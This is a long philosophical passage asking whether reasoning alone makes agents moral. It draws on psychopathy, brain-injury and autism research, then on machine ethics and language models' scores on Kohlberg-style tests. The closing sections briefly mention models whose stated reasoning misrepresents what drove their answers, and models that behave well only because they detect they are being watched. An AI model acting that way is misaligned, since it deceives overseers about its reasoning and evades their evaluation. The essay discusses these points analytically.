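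Studies that use moral dilemmas have produced mixed results. In 2018 Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld combined them in a meta-analysis and found only small links between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement. Several early studies that used Kohlberg's method to score people's reasons had found no deficit. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that different groups of traits on Hare's checklist were related to moral decisions in opposite ways. It offers this as one explanation for the mixed results, since a total score can hide both relationships.

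Psychopathic traits may affect some moral judgements more than others. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports that, in community samples, people with more of these traits differed from others in how they judged acts that frighten people, but hardly differed in how they judged acts that injure them. Perhaps anyone can learn that injuring people is wrong, whereas seeing what is wrong with a threat depends more on being able to imagine the fear. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* found that people with high levels of these traits differed from others in what they said they would do, but not in what they judged acceptable.

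Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths think philosophers have been much too quick to treat psychopaths as morally blind. In *Philosophers on Psychopaths* (2017), they reexamine the evidence philosophers cite, including case studies, and argue that several philosophers misread or oversimplified it, perhaps because they followed social scientists who had done the same. Their review of brain research found the results too inconsistent to support a single conclusion. *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths*, which combined brain-imaging studies, also calls its findings preliminary. In 2020, Jalava, Griffiths and Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen systematically reviewed studies using Hare's checklist and concluded that the evidence did not support the common belief that high scorers have no conscience.

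Some philosophers still think psychopaths lack an important kind of moral understanding. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on the 2012 study, argues that they do not *appreciate* that acts such as murder are wrong, even if they can say so. *Narrative approaches to the morality of persons with antisocial personalities* (2025) reports that many researchers now think laboratory studies have not settled whether psychopaths are responsible.

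Premise 2 therefore holds only in a weaker form. Most psychopaths seem to know roughly what other people consider wrong, but many care less about it. If they reason normally, this still counts against the claim that reasoning produces moral motivation.

### Do psychopaths reason normally?

Wonderly writes in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* that psychopaths typically do at least as well as average on intelligence tests, and that many are skilled manipulators. A 2019 meta-analysis by Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues, however, found a slight negative correlation between psychopathy and intelligence (−0.07), which means that psychopathy accounts for about half of 1% of the variation in intelligence. Psychopaths are therefore about as intelligent as other people, so premise 1 is true if "rational" means "intelligent".

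Shaun Nichols used psychopaths as evidence against empirical rationalism, the claim that our rational faculties produce moral judgement. He argued that if this claim were true, people with defective moral judgement should have some defect of reason. He took Blair's study to show that psychopaths' moral judgement is defective, but argued that neither low intelligence nor poor perspective-taking could explain why. Psychopaths can work out what other people think, and autistic children, who often find this hard, still distinguish moral from conventional rules. Psychopaths clearly lacked a normal emotional response to suffering, so Nichols concluded that this lack explained their judgements.

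This argument is much weaker if psychopaths' moral judgements are nearly normal. The newer results may even count against Nichols's own view, because if people who feel little empathy or guilt judge most acts as everyone else does, moral judgement may depend less on emotion than he and Jesse Prinz think. Nichols and Prinz could reply that people who score high on psychopathy tests still have some of these feelings, or are only repeating what other people say.

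Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, challenges premise 1 by arguing that psychopaths have impaired practical reason, so rationalists can explain psychopaths' moral failings just as well as sentimentalists can. The description of the disorder gives her some support, since psychopaths tend to act on impulse and rarely keep to long-term plans. A man who wants above all to stay out of prison but keeps committing reckless crimes is not acting effectively to achieve his own goal.

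A 1987 experiment by Joseph Newman and two colleagues shows the problem more precisely. Prisoners played a card game for money. Nine of the first ten cards won, then eight of the next ten, and so on until no card won. A sensible player stops about halfway through. The psychopaths played longer than the other prisoners and lost more. But when they had to wait five seconds after each card and could see a record of their results, they did about as well as the others. They could evidently work out when to stop, but didn't unless something made them pause.

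If Maibom is right, these psychopaths are not counterexamples to the sufficiency thesis, because they are not fully rational. Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, also concludes that rationalist accounts are compatible with the evidence. But many impulsive people who ruin themselves by gambling are kind to others, so it is not obvious that the same defect explains callousness. Most of the evidence also comes from prisoners, who may be impulsive partly because careful offenders are harder to catch. Researchers who recruit in prisons are therefore unlikely to find many patient, prudent psychopaths, who would be the best real counterexamples to the sufficiency thesis.

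In a later paper, Maibom warns against drawing quick conclusions about morality from psychopathy. Zarpentine argues that if rational people can be amoral, we may have to give up conceptual rationalism as well to save morality and our status as moral agents.

Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, recommends another defence to rationalists. They should accept that psychopaths' main deficits are emotional, and argue that people need emotions to respond to reasons, so a lack of emotion would be a form of irrationality. This is a plausible defence of the claim that moral requirements are requirements of reason. It is less helpful to the sufficiency thesis, because a defender who includes normal feelings in "rationality" no longer claims that reason is enough without them. Coates bases his argument on the work of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied how losing these feelings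 affects reasoning.

### EVR's collapse

Damasio's best-known patient was an accountant known as EVR. Most writers identify him with Elliot, the patient who lost his job after brain surgery. *Impaired social response reversal* (2000) describes EVR as a successful professional before his illness. When he was 35, surgeons removed a tumour that had damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. His IQ remained well above average, but he went into business with a disreputable partner, lost his savings and divorced twice. He could take hours to choose a restaurant, comparing the menus, the seating and even how busy each place looked.

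Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether he had forgotten how people are supposed to behave. In their 1991 study, he responded to Kohlberg's dilemmas, suggested solutions to everyday social problems and predicted the consequences. *Unravelling moral cognition in acquired brain injury* (Lloyd, Montoya and colleagues, 2021) places his moral reasoning between the late conventional and the early postconventional level, as advanced as that of many healthy adults. He also thought of plenty of sensible solutions to the social problems, but after one such session he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do.

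Damasio proposed that EVR had lost the feelings that normally steer people away from bad options. His group tested patients with similar injuries on a card game with four decks. In two decks, every card wins $100 in play money, but every ten cards also bring losses totaling $1,250, for a net loss of $250. In the other two, every card wins only $50, but every ten cards bring losses totaling $250, for a net gain of $250. Healthy people soon begin to sweat slightly before they take a card from a bad deck, and they learn to avoid those decks. The patients did not sweat beforehand and kept choosing the bad decks.

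EVR's case is strong evidence that intelligence and fairly advanced moral reasoning do not ensure good conduct. Kohlberg could accept this, since he thought that people can reason well and still fail to act. A defender of the sufficiency thesis could reply that EVR was no longer instrumentally rational. This is surely true, since he could hardly run his own life or choose effective means to an end.

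His case is weaker evidence about *morality*. Saver and Damasio called his condition "acquired sociopathy", but he was not particularly cruel or dishonest. Greene and Haidt (2002) point out that frontal patients like him are more likely to hurt themselves than to hurt other people. This is another problem for Maibom, because EVR's practical reason was at least as bad as that of most psychopaths, yet he did not become callous in the way they are. Something besides poor practical reasoning must explain why psychopaths treat others so badly. But EVR had spent 35 years learning to treat people decently before he was ill, and these habits may have survived.

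*Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* disputes the claim that patients like EVR keep all their social knowledge. In 2007 Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues studied six adults with this kind of brain damage who had lost much of their capacity for empathy, embarrassment and guilt. These patients were unusually willing to approve of harming one person directly to save several others, for example by smothering a crying baby so that soldiers wouldn't find a group of people in hiding. On easier moral questions they judged much as healthy people did. Adults who have lost a good deal of moral feeling can therefore still make most moral judgements normally. This supports Joshua May's view that mature judgement does not need such feelings, though these patients had grown up with them.

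### People injured in infancy

In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered damage to the same part of the brain before they were old enough to learn any moral rules. A car had run over one of them, a woman of 20, when she was 15 months old. The other, a man of 23, had had a tumour removed at three months. Both seemed to recover well. They grew up in stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings developed normally.

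The woman began to worry her parents at three because punishment had no effect on her. As a teenager she stole, lied constantly and attacked people. The man's problems were milder until he left school, when he ran up large debts, stole and sometimes assaulted others. Neither showed any guilt. Unlike typical psychopaths, they were impulsive in their aggression and told lies that were almost childishly easy to see through.

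The two patients scored in the normal range, between the 25th and 75th percentiles, on six parts of a standard intelligence test. But both reasoned about Kohlberg's dilemmas at the preconventional level, mainly about how to avoid punishment. Anderson and his colleagues considered this typical of ten-year-olds. In another test, the patients had to say how a story would continue after an event such as receiving too much money by mistake in a business deal, which is almost exactly Daniel's situation. They seldom mentioned the likely consequences of each choice.

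They reasoned very differently from people injured in adulthood. Anderson's group compared them with six patients injured between the ages of 26 and 51. These patients also failed the four-deck card game, but their moral reasoning was at the conventional level or higher.

| | Injured before 16 months | EVR, injured at 35 |
|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence** | Normal | Well above average |
| **Moral reasoning** | Preconventional | Late conventional to early postconventional |
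| **Conduct** | Stealing, lying and violence from youth | Ruinous decisions, mostly harmful to himself |

Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014), in *Arrested development*, studied a larger group of eight people who were injured before they were 17. They asked yes-or-no questions about 50 situations instead of using Kohlberg's dilemmas, so we don't know what stage these people had reached. According to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral* (2014), the patients were unusually willing to break moral rules for their own benefit. One said it would be fine to lie on a résumé or to harm an annoying boss.

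Like everyone else, these patients usually approved of telling a lie to save others from physical harm, so they were not indifferent to other people. They had trouble only with weighing someone else's welfare against their own interests. Those injured before the age of five gave the most selfish answers, those injured at school age gave fewer, and people injured as adults answered much like healthy people.

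### Learning to reason morally and continuing to do so

The brain injuries suggest that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex seems to help people acquire moral concepts, but that those who already have them can use them without it, at least when a researcher describes the problem and asks for an answer. Hearing plays a similar role in speech. A woman who loses her hearing at 40 can still speak, while a child born deaf will find it much harder to learn to speak.

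The region's contribution may be emotional. A child who grabs a toy sees the other child cry and hears a parent object, and normally comes to feel that grabbing is bad. The Iowa researchers think that children with this injury do not learn properly from such experiences. If so, feelings are necessary for normal moral development, even though adults can make moral judgments without many of them. May allowed for this possibility.

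The injury might also have held back moral reasoning indirectly. The woman in the 1999 study had no friends and spent much of her adolescence in treatment facilities, so she had little of the practice with equals that Piaget and Kohlberg considered essential. Alternatively, the damage may have affected development beyond the injured area. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* suggests that distant parts of the brain may need normal connections with this region to develop.

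The 1999 patients are evidence that normal intelligence is not sufficient for mature moral reasoning. Their cases are consistent with the precondition thesis, which allows people to reason at a lower moral stage than their logic permits. But they are not a proper test of it, because nobody reports having given the patients Piaget's tasks. Both patients also failed a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead, so their logic may have been impaired too.

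The evidence also comes from very few patients. Among the eight patients in the 1999 comparison, the two with preconventional reasoning were the two with early injuries. If age at injury made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in 28, which is too weak a result to support a theory of moral development. In Lloyd and colleagues' review, the evidence that adults keep their stage of moral reasoning after a brain injury comes from only two studies, with seven patients in all. The same research group in Iowa carried out both, and EVR, the only patient in the first, may also be one of the six in the second.

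A larger problem is that these people may have come to researchers' attention because of their bad behaviour. In 1990 Bruce Price and colleagues described two more adults with early frontal damage and immature moral reasoning, both of whom had become psychiatric patients because of their behaviour. Someone who had the same injury in infancy and grew into a considerate adult might never see a neurologist again. Later work by Anderson's group found some variation in how such children turn out.

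Lloyd and colleagues see a trend for people injured at a later age to reason at higher levels. But they report some cases inconsistently. For example, they put a patient injured at seven at the conventional level in their text and at the preconventional level in their table. Results for people injured as teenagers are mixed. In two studies, they were closer to their peers in what they decided to do than in the reasons they gave. A test that scores reasons may therefore exaggerate how badly such an injury affects conduct.

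### Autism and concern for reasons

Autism is a developmental condition that affects communication and often involves intense, narrow interests. Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others are thinking or feeling. If moral agency depended on the ability to do this, we would expect these autistic people to resemble psychopaths, but most of them clearly don't.

In *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (2002), Jeanette Kennett argues from this contrast that Kant understood moral agency better than Hume did.

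1. Psychopaths and autistic people both lack empathy.
2. Many autistic people are nevertheless moral agents, and psychopaths are not.
3. So a lack of empathy cannot be what makes psychopaths amoral.
4. Autistic moral agents are moved by the thought that something is a reason to act.
5. So this concern for reasons, and not empathy, is essential to moral agency.

Suppose an autistic bookkeeper, Ruth, doesn't notice that her blunt remark has upset a client. When a colleague tells her, she is dismayed, asks what was wrong with the remark, and works out a rule to avoid doing it again. Ruth has not felt the client's distress, but she cares about whether she has treated the client properly. In a passage quoted in *Psychopathy, Mindreading, and Moral Responsibility* (2010), Kennett calls people like Ruth "conscientious, though often clumsy, moral agents".

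Even if Kennett is right, this doesn't show that reasoning *ability* makes people moral. Daniel reasons well, but he lacks Ruth's concern to do what she has reason to do. Hume's followers would call that concern a calm passion. The philosopher Victoria McGeer makes a similar reply, tracing the moral seriousness of some autistic people to a strong feeling for order. This may be true of some of them, but a feeling for order could just as well make someone insist on a pointless timetable. Kennett can fairly say that it doesn't explain why Ruth wants to know whether her rule is *justified*.

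Step 1 is the weakest part of the argument, because "empathy" has two meanings. Cognitive empathy is working out what somebody thinks or feels, while affective empathy is being moved by it. In 2010 Alice Jones, Francesca Happé and colleagues compared the two in 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Boys with psychopathic tendencies could tell what other people were thinking but said they cared less about their victims' feelings. Autistic boys found it harder to tell what people were thinking but said they cared about victims' feelings roughly as much as other boys did.

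A follower of Hume can therefore accept that Ruth is a moral agent and explain this by her sympathy, since she minds once she learns that the client is upset. Michael Slote similarly replies to Kennett that some autistic people may be capable of empathy even if they miss social cues. On this view, the contrast with psychopaths suggests that being moved by other people's feelings matters more than being good at detecting them. That undermines Kennett's case against Hume, but it doesn't show that concern for reasons is unimportant, since people like Ruth may have both sympathy and a concern for reasons.

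Even the claim that autistic people are poor at reading others is disputed. *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) criticises philosophers who infer from this claim that autistic people have limited moral agency or, in Deborah Barnbaum's extreme version, that they are outside the moral community. The sociologist Damian Milton argues that non-autistic people are often bad at reading autistic people too. A test designed around non-autistic faces and conversations would miss those failures.

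Research on moral judgement in autism does not support Barnbaum's view. Blair found in 1996 that autistic children distinguished moral from conventional rules, including children who failed simple tests of understanding other people's beliefs. In a 2016 review, Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian concluded that autistic children manage basic moral judgements but have more difficulty when they must consider intentions. Joseph Moran and colleagues found something similar in 2011 in a small group of autistic adults, who blamed people more for accidental harm than other adults did. In a systematic review, Erin Dempsey and colleagues identified 29 studies of moral judgement in autistic children and adults. The studies' findings varied, and the reviewers urged researchers not to assume that autistic people have a deficit.

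One experiment tested conduct under Daniel's kind of temptation. In 2021 Yang Hu and colleagues offered autistic and non-autistic adults money for themselves on condition that a morally bad cause also benefited. The autistic adults were much more likely to refuse. Their refusals could reflect firmer principles or less flexible thinking, and it is hard to tell which with so few participants.

These results are some evidence against Kohlberg's sequence from logic to action, in which each moral stage requires perspective-taking. Children who can't yet work out what someone else believes seem to grasp that hitting is wrong in a way that breaking a classroom rule is not. But this distinction is much simpler than the reasoning Kohlberg scored, and he would roughly expect people who find perspective-taking hard to have difficulty with intentions. The research has also concentrated on autistic people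 who speak fluently and have no intellectual disability, so it provides little evidence about other autistic people.

### The cases compared

| Case | What is impaired | What is preserved | What comes under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with high psychopathy scores | Remorse and concern for others in many of them; often impulse control | Intelligence; most knowledge of right and wrong | The sufficiency thesis, if "rational" means intelligent; also the view that moral judgement needs strong moral feelings |
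| EVR, injured at 35 | Decisions in daily life | High intelligence; fairly advanced moral reasoning | The claim that good moral reasoning ensures good conduct |
| Six adults studied in 2007 | Empathy, embarrassment and guilt | Intelligence; most moral judgements | The claim that adults need these feelings whenever they judge |
| Two people injured before 16 months | Moral reasoning, conduct, guilt and planning | Normal intelligence | The claim that intelligence is enough for mature moral reasoning |
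| Autistic people without intellectual disability | Often, reading other people's thoughts; sometimes, judging accidents | Basic moral judgement; often, concern for others and for reasons | The claim that moral agency requires skill at reading others |

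## Whether an artificial reasoner would be moral

Everyone in the clinical cases had some feelings and grew up among other people, so none of them shows what reasoning can do by itself. A machine that reasoned well and felt nothing would be a cleaner test of the sufficiency thesis. Philosophers disagree about whether such a machine could be a moral agent and whether its reasoning would make it a good one.

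### Rational robots

In 2012 the philosopher Keith Abney argued that a robot without emotions could be a moral agent. He accepted that emotions contribute to people's moral decisions, but thought that the ability to deliberate and choose rationally makes something a moral agent. Daniel, the dishonest accountant, has this ability, so he is a moral agent on Abney's view, and a robot just like him would be one too. Abney's claim therefore doesn't support the sufficiency thesis if becoming moral means becoming good.

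Bongani Mabaso (2020), in *Robots are not ethical like people*, defends a related view using computational rationality. A computationally rational agent makes the best decision it can with limited information, time and computing power. A delivery robot, for example, may take a fairly good route at once instead of spending an hour calculating the best one. He argues that moral decisions are a special case of such decision-making. An agent that has to decide whether to break a promise also has limited time and information, so engineers can apply the methods they already use for other decisions.

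He borrows his criteria for moral agency from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders. An agent must be able to respond to its surroundings, adapt to them, and change its own state without outside prompting. Computers can do all of this, and the criteria don't include feeling. In his design, one part of the robot chooses an ethical theory and a program for applying it, while another part learns from the results. The robot also explains its decisions to people and accepts correction.

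Mabaso defends artificial moral agency only in what he calls a weak sense. We could appropriately hold the robots he describes responsible for their actions, but they could make only some moral decisions, because he thinks others require more than rationality. He also distinguishes moral agency from moral goodness. His robots would learn good behaviour by following the example of morally admirable people, so even he doesn't expect a robot to become good just by being rational.

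### Whether a moral agent has to feel

Kenneth Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, says that a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and to tell right from wrong. He thinks it reasonable to assume that both abilities require consciousness, though neither is defined in terms of it. Moral agents are accountable for what they do, and it makes sense to praise or punish only a being that can feel something like pride or shame.

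He also offers a counterexample to Floridi and Sanders's criteria. A rattlesnake responds to its surroundings, acts on its own and can apparently learn, yet nobody thinks it does wrong when it kills. Mabaso replies that a snake acts on instinct and can't learn moral values, whereas engineers could program a robot to simulate learning them. Mabaso gives up part of his position with this reply, because the ability to learn moral values is not one of the three criteria he started with.

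Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that moral agency requires sentience, which is at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. A moral zombie is an imaginary being that acts just like a person but feels nothing, and she thinks computer programs are already a little like this. In her view, nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without knowing what pain feels like. She also argues that a being that feels nothing can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons. At most it has a list of "values" with a numerical weight for each. If a robot offers to carry your shopping, it is only following an instruction, and the ache in your arms is not its reason for helping.

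Véliz adds that you can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only reprogram it. This was easier to believe in 2021 than it is now, because language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, often change their answers when a user gives them an argument. She could reply that the argument doesn't matter to the model, but that reply relies on her claim about feeling.

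In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Jen Semler (2025) argues that a being could act intentionally, have moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons without feeling anything. Many of the beliefs and desires that explain our actions have no particular feel. In her example, Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but having this belief doesn't feel like anything.

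Pain is a harder case, and Semler accepts that a being that had never felt it would lack part of the concept. But the being could still know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. She thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations. She judges moral understanding by a list of abilities, such as explaining in your own words why an act is wrong and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. None of them seems to require feeling. On praise, she replies that if we praise people partly to make them happy, praising a robot that feels nothing wouldn't serve that purpose, but the robot could still deserve credit for acting on a moral reason.

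Semler's argument is more convincing about knowledge than about caring. She assumes that her robot, which helps a stranger for a moral reason, already has a desire to do what is right. Véliz would deny that something without feelings can have a real desire, while Semler thinks we can define desires by what they lead an agent to do. On either view, the robot's reasoning did not create the desire, and someone presumably had to build it in or train it. With Daniel's desires, the robot would have reasoned just as well and kept the client's money. Semler's argument therefore removes an obstacle to artificial moral agency but does not support the sufficiency thesis.

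### Intelligence and final goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known reason to doubt that an intelligent machine would be good. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. A machine could be brilliant at physics, strategy and persuasion, and use all three only to calculate more digits of pi. The name compares intelligence and goals to the perpendicular, or orthogonal, axes of a graph, because we can't infer an agent's goals from its intelligence.

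Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is close to instrumental rationality. His thesis is very plausible when intelligence is understood this way. A program that finds the fastest route is equally useful to an ambulance driver and a burglar, and there seems to be no reason why a better program would favour the ambulance driver. If the thesis is true, instrumental rationality is not sufficient for moral development in machines.

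The thesis is only about what is possible and does not predict which goals machines will have. The word "almost" allows for exceptions, and Bostrom suggests that a very simple system may be unable to have a very complicated goal. This is a little like the precondition thesis, since a mind might need a good deal of intelligence before it could aim at anything as complicated as justice.

A Kantian can reject the orthogonality thesis as a claim about *rationality*. For Kant, reason also tests an agent's ends and the policies by which it pursues them. If a machine built to calculate pi demolished a city to make room for more computers, a Kantian would call it irrational, however well it had planned the demolition. Bostrom could accept this, because his thesis is about intelligence in the sense of skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.

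They disagree only if the Kantian also claims that a machine could not plan so well without reflecting on its goals, and that this reflection would commit it to morality. For reflection to make the machine moral, Korsgaard's or Gewirth's argument would have to succeed, and the machine would have to act on its conclusion. Otherwise the Kantian can say only that the machine is irrational, and that would not stop it from harming the city.

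### Whether reflection would change a machine's goals

According to one published argument, a sufficiently reflective agent would come to act morally. The argument's term "wanton" comes from Harry Frankfurt, who used it in 1971 for a being that acts on its desires without caring which desire moves it. He thought that animals and very young children are wantons.

1. A wanton's actions depend on several forces, such as habit, emotion and its sense of what is worth doing.
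2. It learns to reason in a general way, because this is useful for many tasks.
3. In time it reasons about itself, and sees that it could be mistaken about what is worth doing.
4. It comes to prefer acting on the most reliable judgement it can form about this, and not on habit or emotion.
5. Agents who know enough and reason for long enough agree that reducing suffering and promoting wellbeing are among the things most worth doing.
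6. So the agent will act to reduce suffering and promote wellbeing.

The first four steps describe fairly well how some thoughtful people change as they grow up. Step 4 is not certain, since a machine that wanted only digits of pi might never wonder whether they were worth having. Step 5 matters most, but it is only an assumption. Street's coherent Caligula could complete the first four steps and conclude, after careful thought, that making people suffer is the most worthwhile thing to do. The argument also includes the concession that any real machine will pick up human biases from its designers and training data, and that these will make it more likely to care about suffering. This is plausible, but it means reasoning would not be the only cause of the machine's good behaviour.

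In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Peter Railton (2020) explores the less ambitious idea that general intelligence and sensitivity to moral considerations may have a common root. If so, engineers couldn't remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its intelligence. He points out that babies have to understand the people around them to predict what will happen, and that human intelligence depends on people sharing knowledge and keeping to common rules. A community of self-driving cars that pooled what they learned would drive better than one that didn't. Selfish individuals can exploit such a community, but he doubts they could build one. Like Semler, he does not think a machine would need human feelings to take part.

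Railton gives a good reason to expect intelligent machines to become skilled at working out what others want. But he also says that the machine must give other people's goals "intrinsic weight", and being skilled at working out those goals doesn't make a machine give them weight. Daniel predicts very well what his client and the auditor will think, but gives their goals no weight. The benefits of cooperation may give a machine a reason to keep its agreements while it depends on others, but less reason when it can cheat unnoticed or no longer needs their help.

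### Language models and the Defining Issues Test

Researchers have given some of Kohlberg's dilemmas to language models, and the models' scores have risen quickly. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) tested seven models that are now obsolete, including GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. It used five of the six dilemmas from the original Defining Issues Test. It left out the sixth, about a doctor who could give a suffering patient an overdose of painkillers, because most of the models wouldn't respond to it.

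The old dilemmas might have been in the models' training data, so Tanmay and colleagues also wrote four new ones. In one, Timmy has to choose between attending a friend's wedding and fixing an urgent software fault that threatens customers' privacy. In another, Rajesh can rent a house in a vegetarian neighbourhood only by hiding that he eats meat at home. Each dilemma came with 12 considerations. Because a model might favour whatever came first on the list, the researchers varied the order of the considerations and possible verdicts, which gave 48 versions of each dilemma.

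On the P index, GPT-3 did no better than random choice. If 3 of the 12 considerations are postconventional, for example, random choice scores 25 out of 100 on average. Most of the later models scored in the range of ordinary adults and college students, and GPT-4 scored about as high as graduate students. But on two of the nine dilemmas, no model beat random choice, and on one of the new dilemmas, GPT-4 did worse than most of the other models.

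GPT-3's random score differs from a low Kohlberg stage, because a child at Stage 2 has a definite way of judging and GPT-3 apparently had none. The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 therefore doesn't show a climb through Kohlberg's stages. Size also can't explain the whole improvement. By Tanmay and colleagues' figures, GPT-3 and ChatGPT had the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), yet only ChatGPT did better than random choice. The difference must have come largely from how the developers trained ChatGPT.

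### Stage 5 answers from thirteen models

Asking models to produce their own reasons about moral dilemmas is closer to Kohlberg's interview. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave six dilemmas to 13 models, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1 and the much smaller Ministral 8B. The dilemmas were about Heinz, a runaway trolley, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. The models answered each one under three kinds of prompt, which asked for a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning, or an answer in the role of a moral philosopher. A language model then assigned a stage to each of more than 600 answers, and the researchers compared the results from three such judges.

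| Kohlberg's stage | Language models' answers | Typical adults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

The models gave 86% of their answers at the postconventional level, which typical adults reach about 20% of the time. Larger models tended to score higher, but even Ministral 8B averaged 5.17, and no model averaged below 5. Changing the instructions made no reliable difference, though the average was 5.20 when the models answered directly and 5.61 when they were told to play a philosopher.

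There is reason to be cautious about the last row of the table. Kohlberg's group dropped Stage 6 from their manual, so the models' Stage 6 scores have no equivalent in his final results. The judges were also language models, and may favor the talk of dignity and universal rights that the other models tend to produce. A trained scorer who pressed the models for reasons, as Kohlberg's interviewers did with their subjects, might have given lower scores.

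Kasat and colleagues conclude that the models practise "moral ventriloquism", which means they have learned to talk like mature moral reasoners without having developed as people do. One of the paper's weaker reasons is that the models' scores are so unlike those of human adults. But this would also be true of an excellent moral reasoner, so it doesn't show that the models are only imitating one.

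Each model also reasoned at nearly the same stage whatever the dilemma. The average stage ranged only from 5.28 for the stolen food dilemma to 5.61 for the trolley dilemma. People vary more than this, but they too reason mostly at one stage, as Kohlberg's theory predicts. Two answers at Stage 5 can also differ completely in content. For example, a model might defend Heinz by appealing to the value of life, then condemn a broken promise by appealing to trust.

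The third reason is that some models' choices did not match the reasons they gave. Across all the models, the stage of the reasons a model gave was fairly closely related to the action it chose (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that the researchers considered more typical of Stage 3 or 4. The largest models trained for reasoning, such as DeepSeek R1, were the most consistent.

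If a model writes that life matters more than property and then concludes that Heinz should let his wife die, it has clearly contradicted itself. But Kohlberg's stages don't depend on which choice is made, so the researchers had to make a further assumption to call a *choice* typical of Stage 3, and they may have counted some consistent answers as inconsistent. The models also only stated their choices and didn't have to act on them, so the experiment can't measure the gap between judgement and conduct.

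### What a high score is worth

Stage 5 answers are better evidence of Stage 5 reasoning in people than in language models. People have trouble even paraphrasing reasoning far above their own stage, so someone who produces fluent Stage 5 arguments under questioning has probably reached Stage 5, or nearly so. A language model's training text almost certainly includes textbooks that print sample answers to the Heinz dilemma for every stage. Developers then train most models on people's ratings of their answers. Kasat and colleagues argue that raters tend to reward answers that mention rights and universal principles, so the models learn to use this language whenever a question looks like a moral dilemma.

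Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose we start out thinking a speaker is equally likely to be able or unable to really reason from principle. If 90% of people who can reason this way would give a fluent Stage 5 answer, but only 5% of those who can't would, hearing such an answer from a person should raise our confidence that they can from 50% to about 95%. If the figures for language models are 90% and 80%, hearing the same answer from a model should raise our confidence only to about 53%.

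The explanation from training is plausible but unproven. Models trained on people's ratings used a richer moral vocabulary than models trained mainly for programming, but the effect of training type on stage was not statistically significant. Comparing the same model before and after training on people's ratings would be a better test. Learning moral language from others doesn't rule out understanding it, since children learn it that way too. The scores don't show how the model came to give these answers, while Kohlberg's repeated interviews provided such evidence for people.

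The reasons a model gives raise a similar problem. Kasat and colleagues cite experiments in which a model's step-by-step explanation misrepresented what had determined its answer. A model's stage score may therefore show only how it defends its verdicts, as Haidt suspects of people's scores.

The results are also hard to use as a test of Kohlberg's precondition thesis. A small model that gives Stage 5 answers but fails the logic problems Kohlberg would expect it to solve would be a counterexample if its answers showed real Stage 5 reasoning. But Kohlberg's supporters could reasonably say that the model had only learned the words. Researchers could check this by writing dilemmas unlike any in the training data, changing one morally important fact at a time, and seeing whether the model's verdict and reasons change as they should.

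Researchers could also give a model real tasks and observe whether it cheats. This would be more direct evidence of its behavior, but it would not measure moral development. A model may avoid cheating because its developers trained it to, or because it has detected signs that someone is watching.
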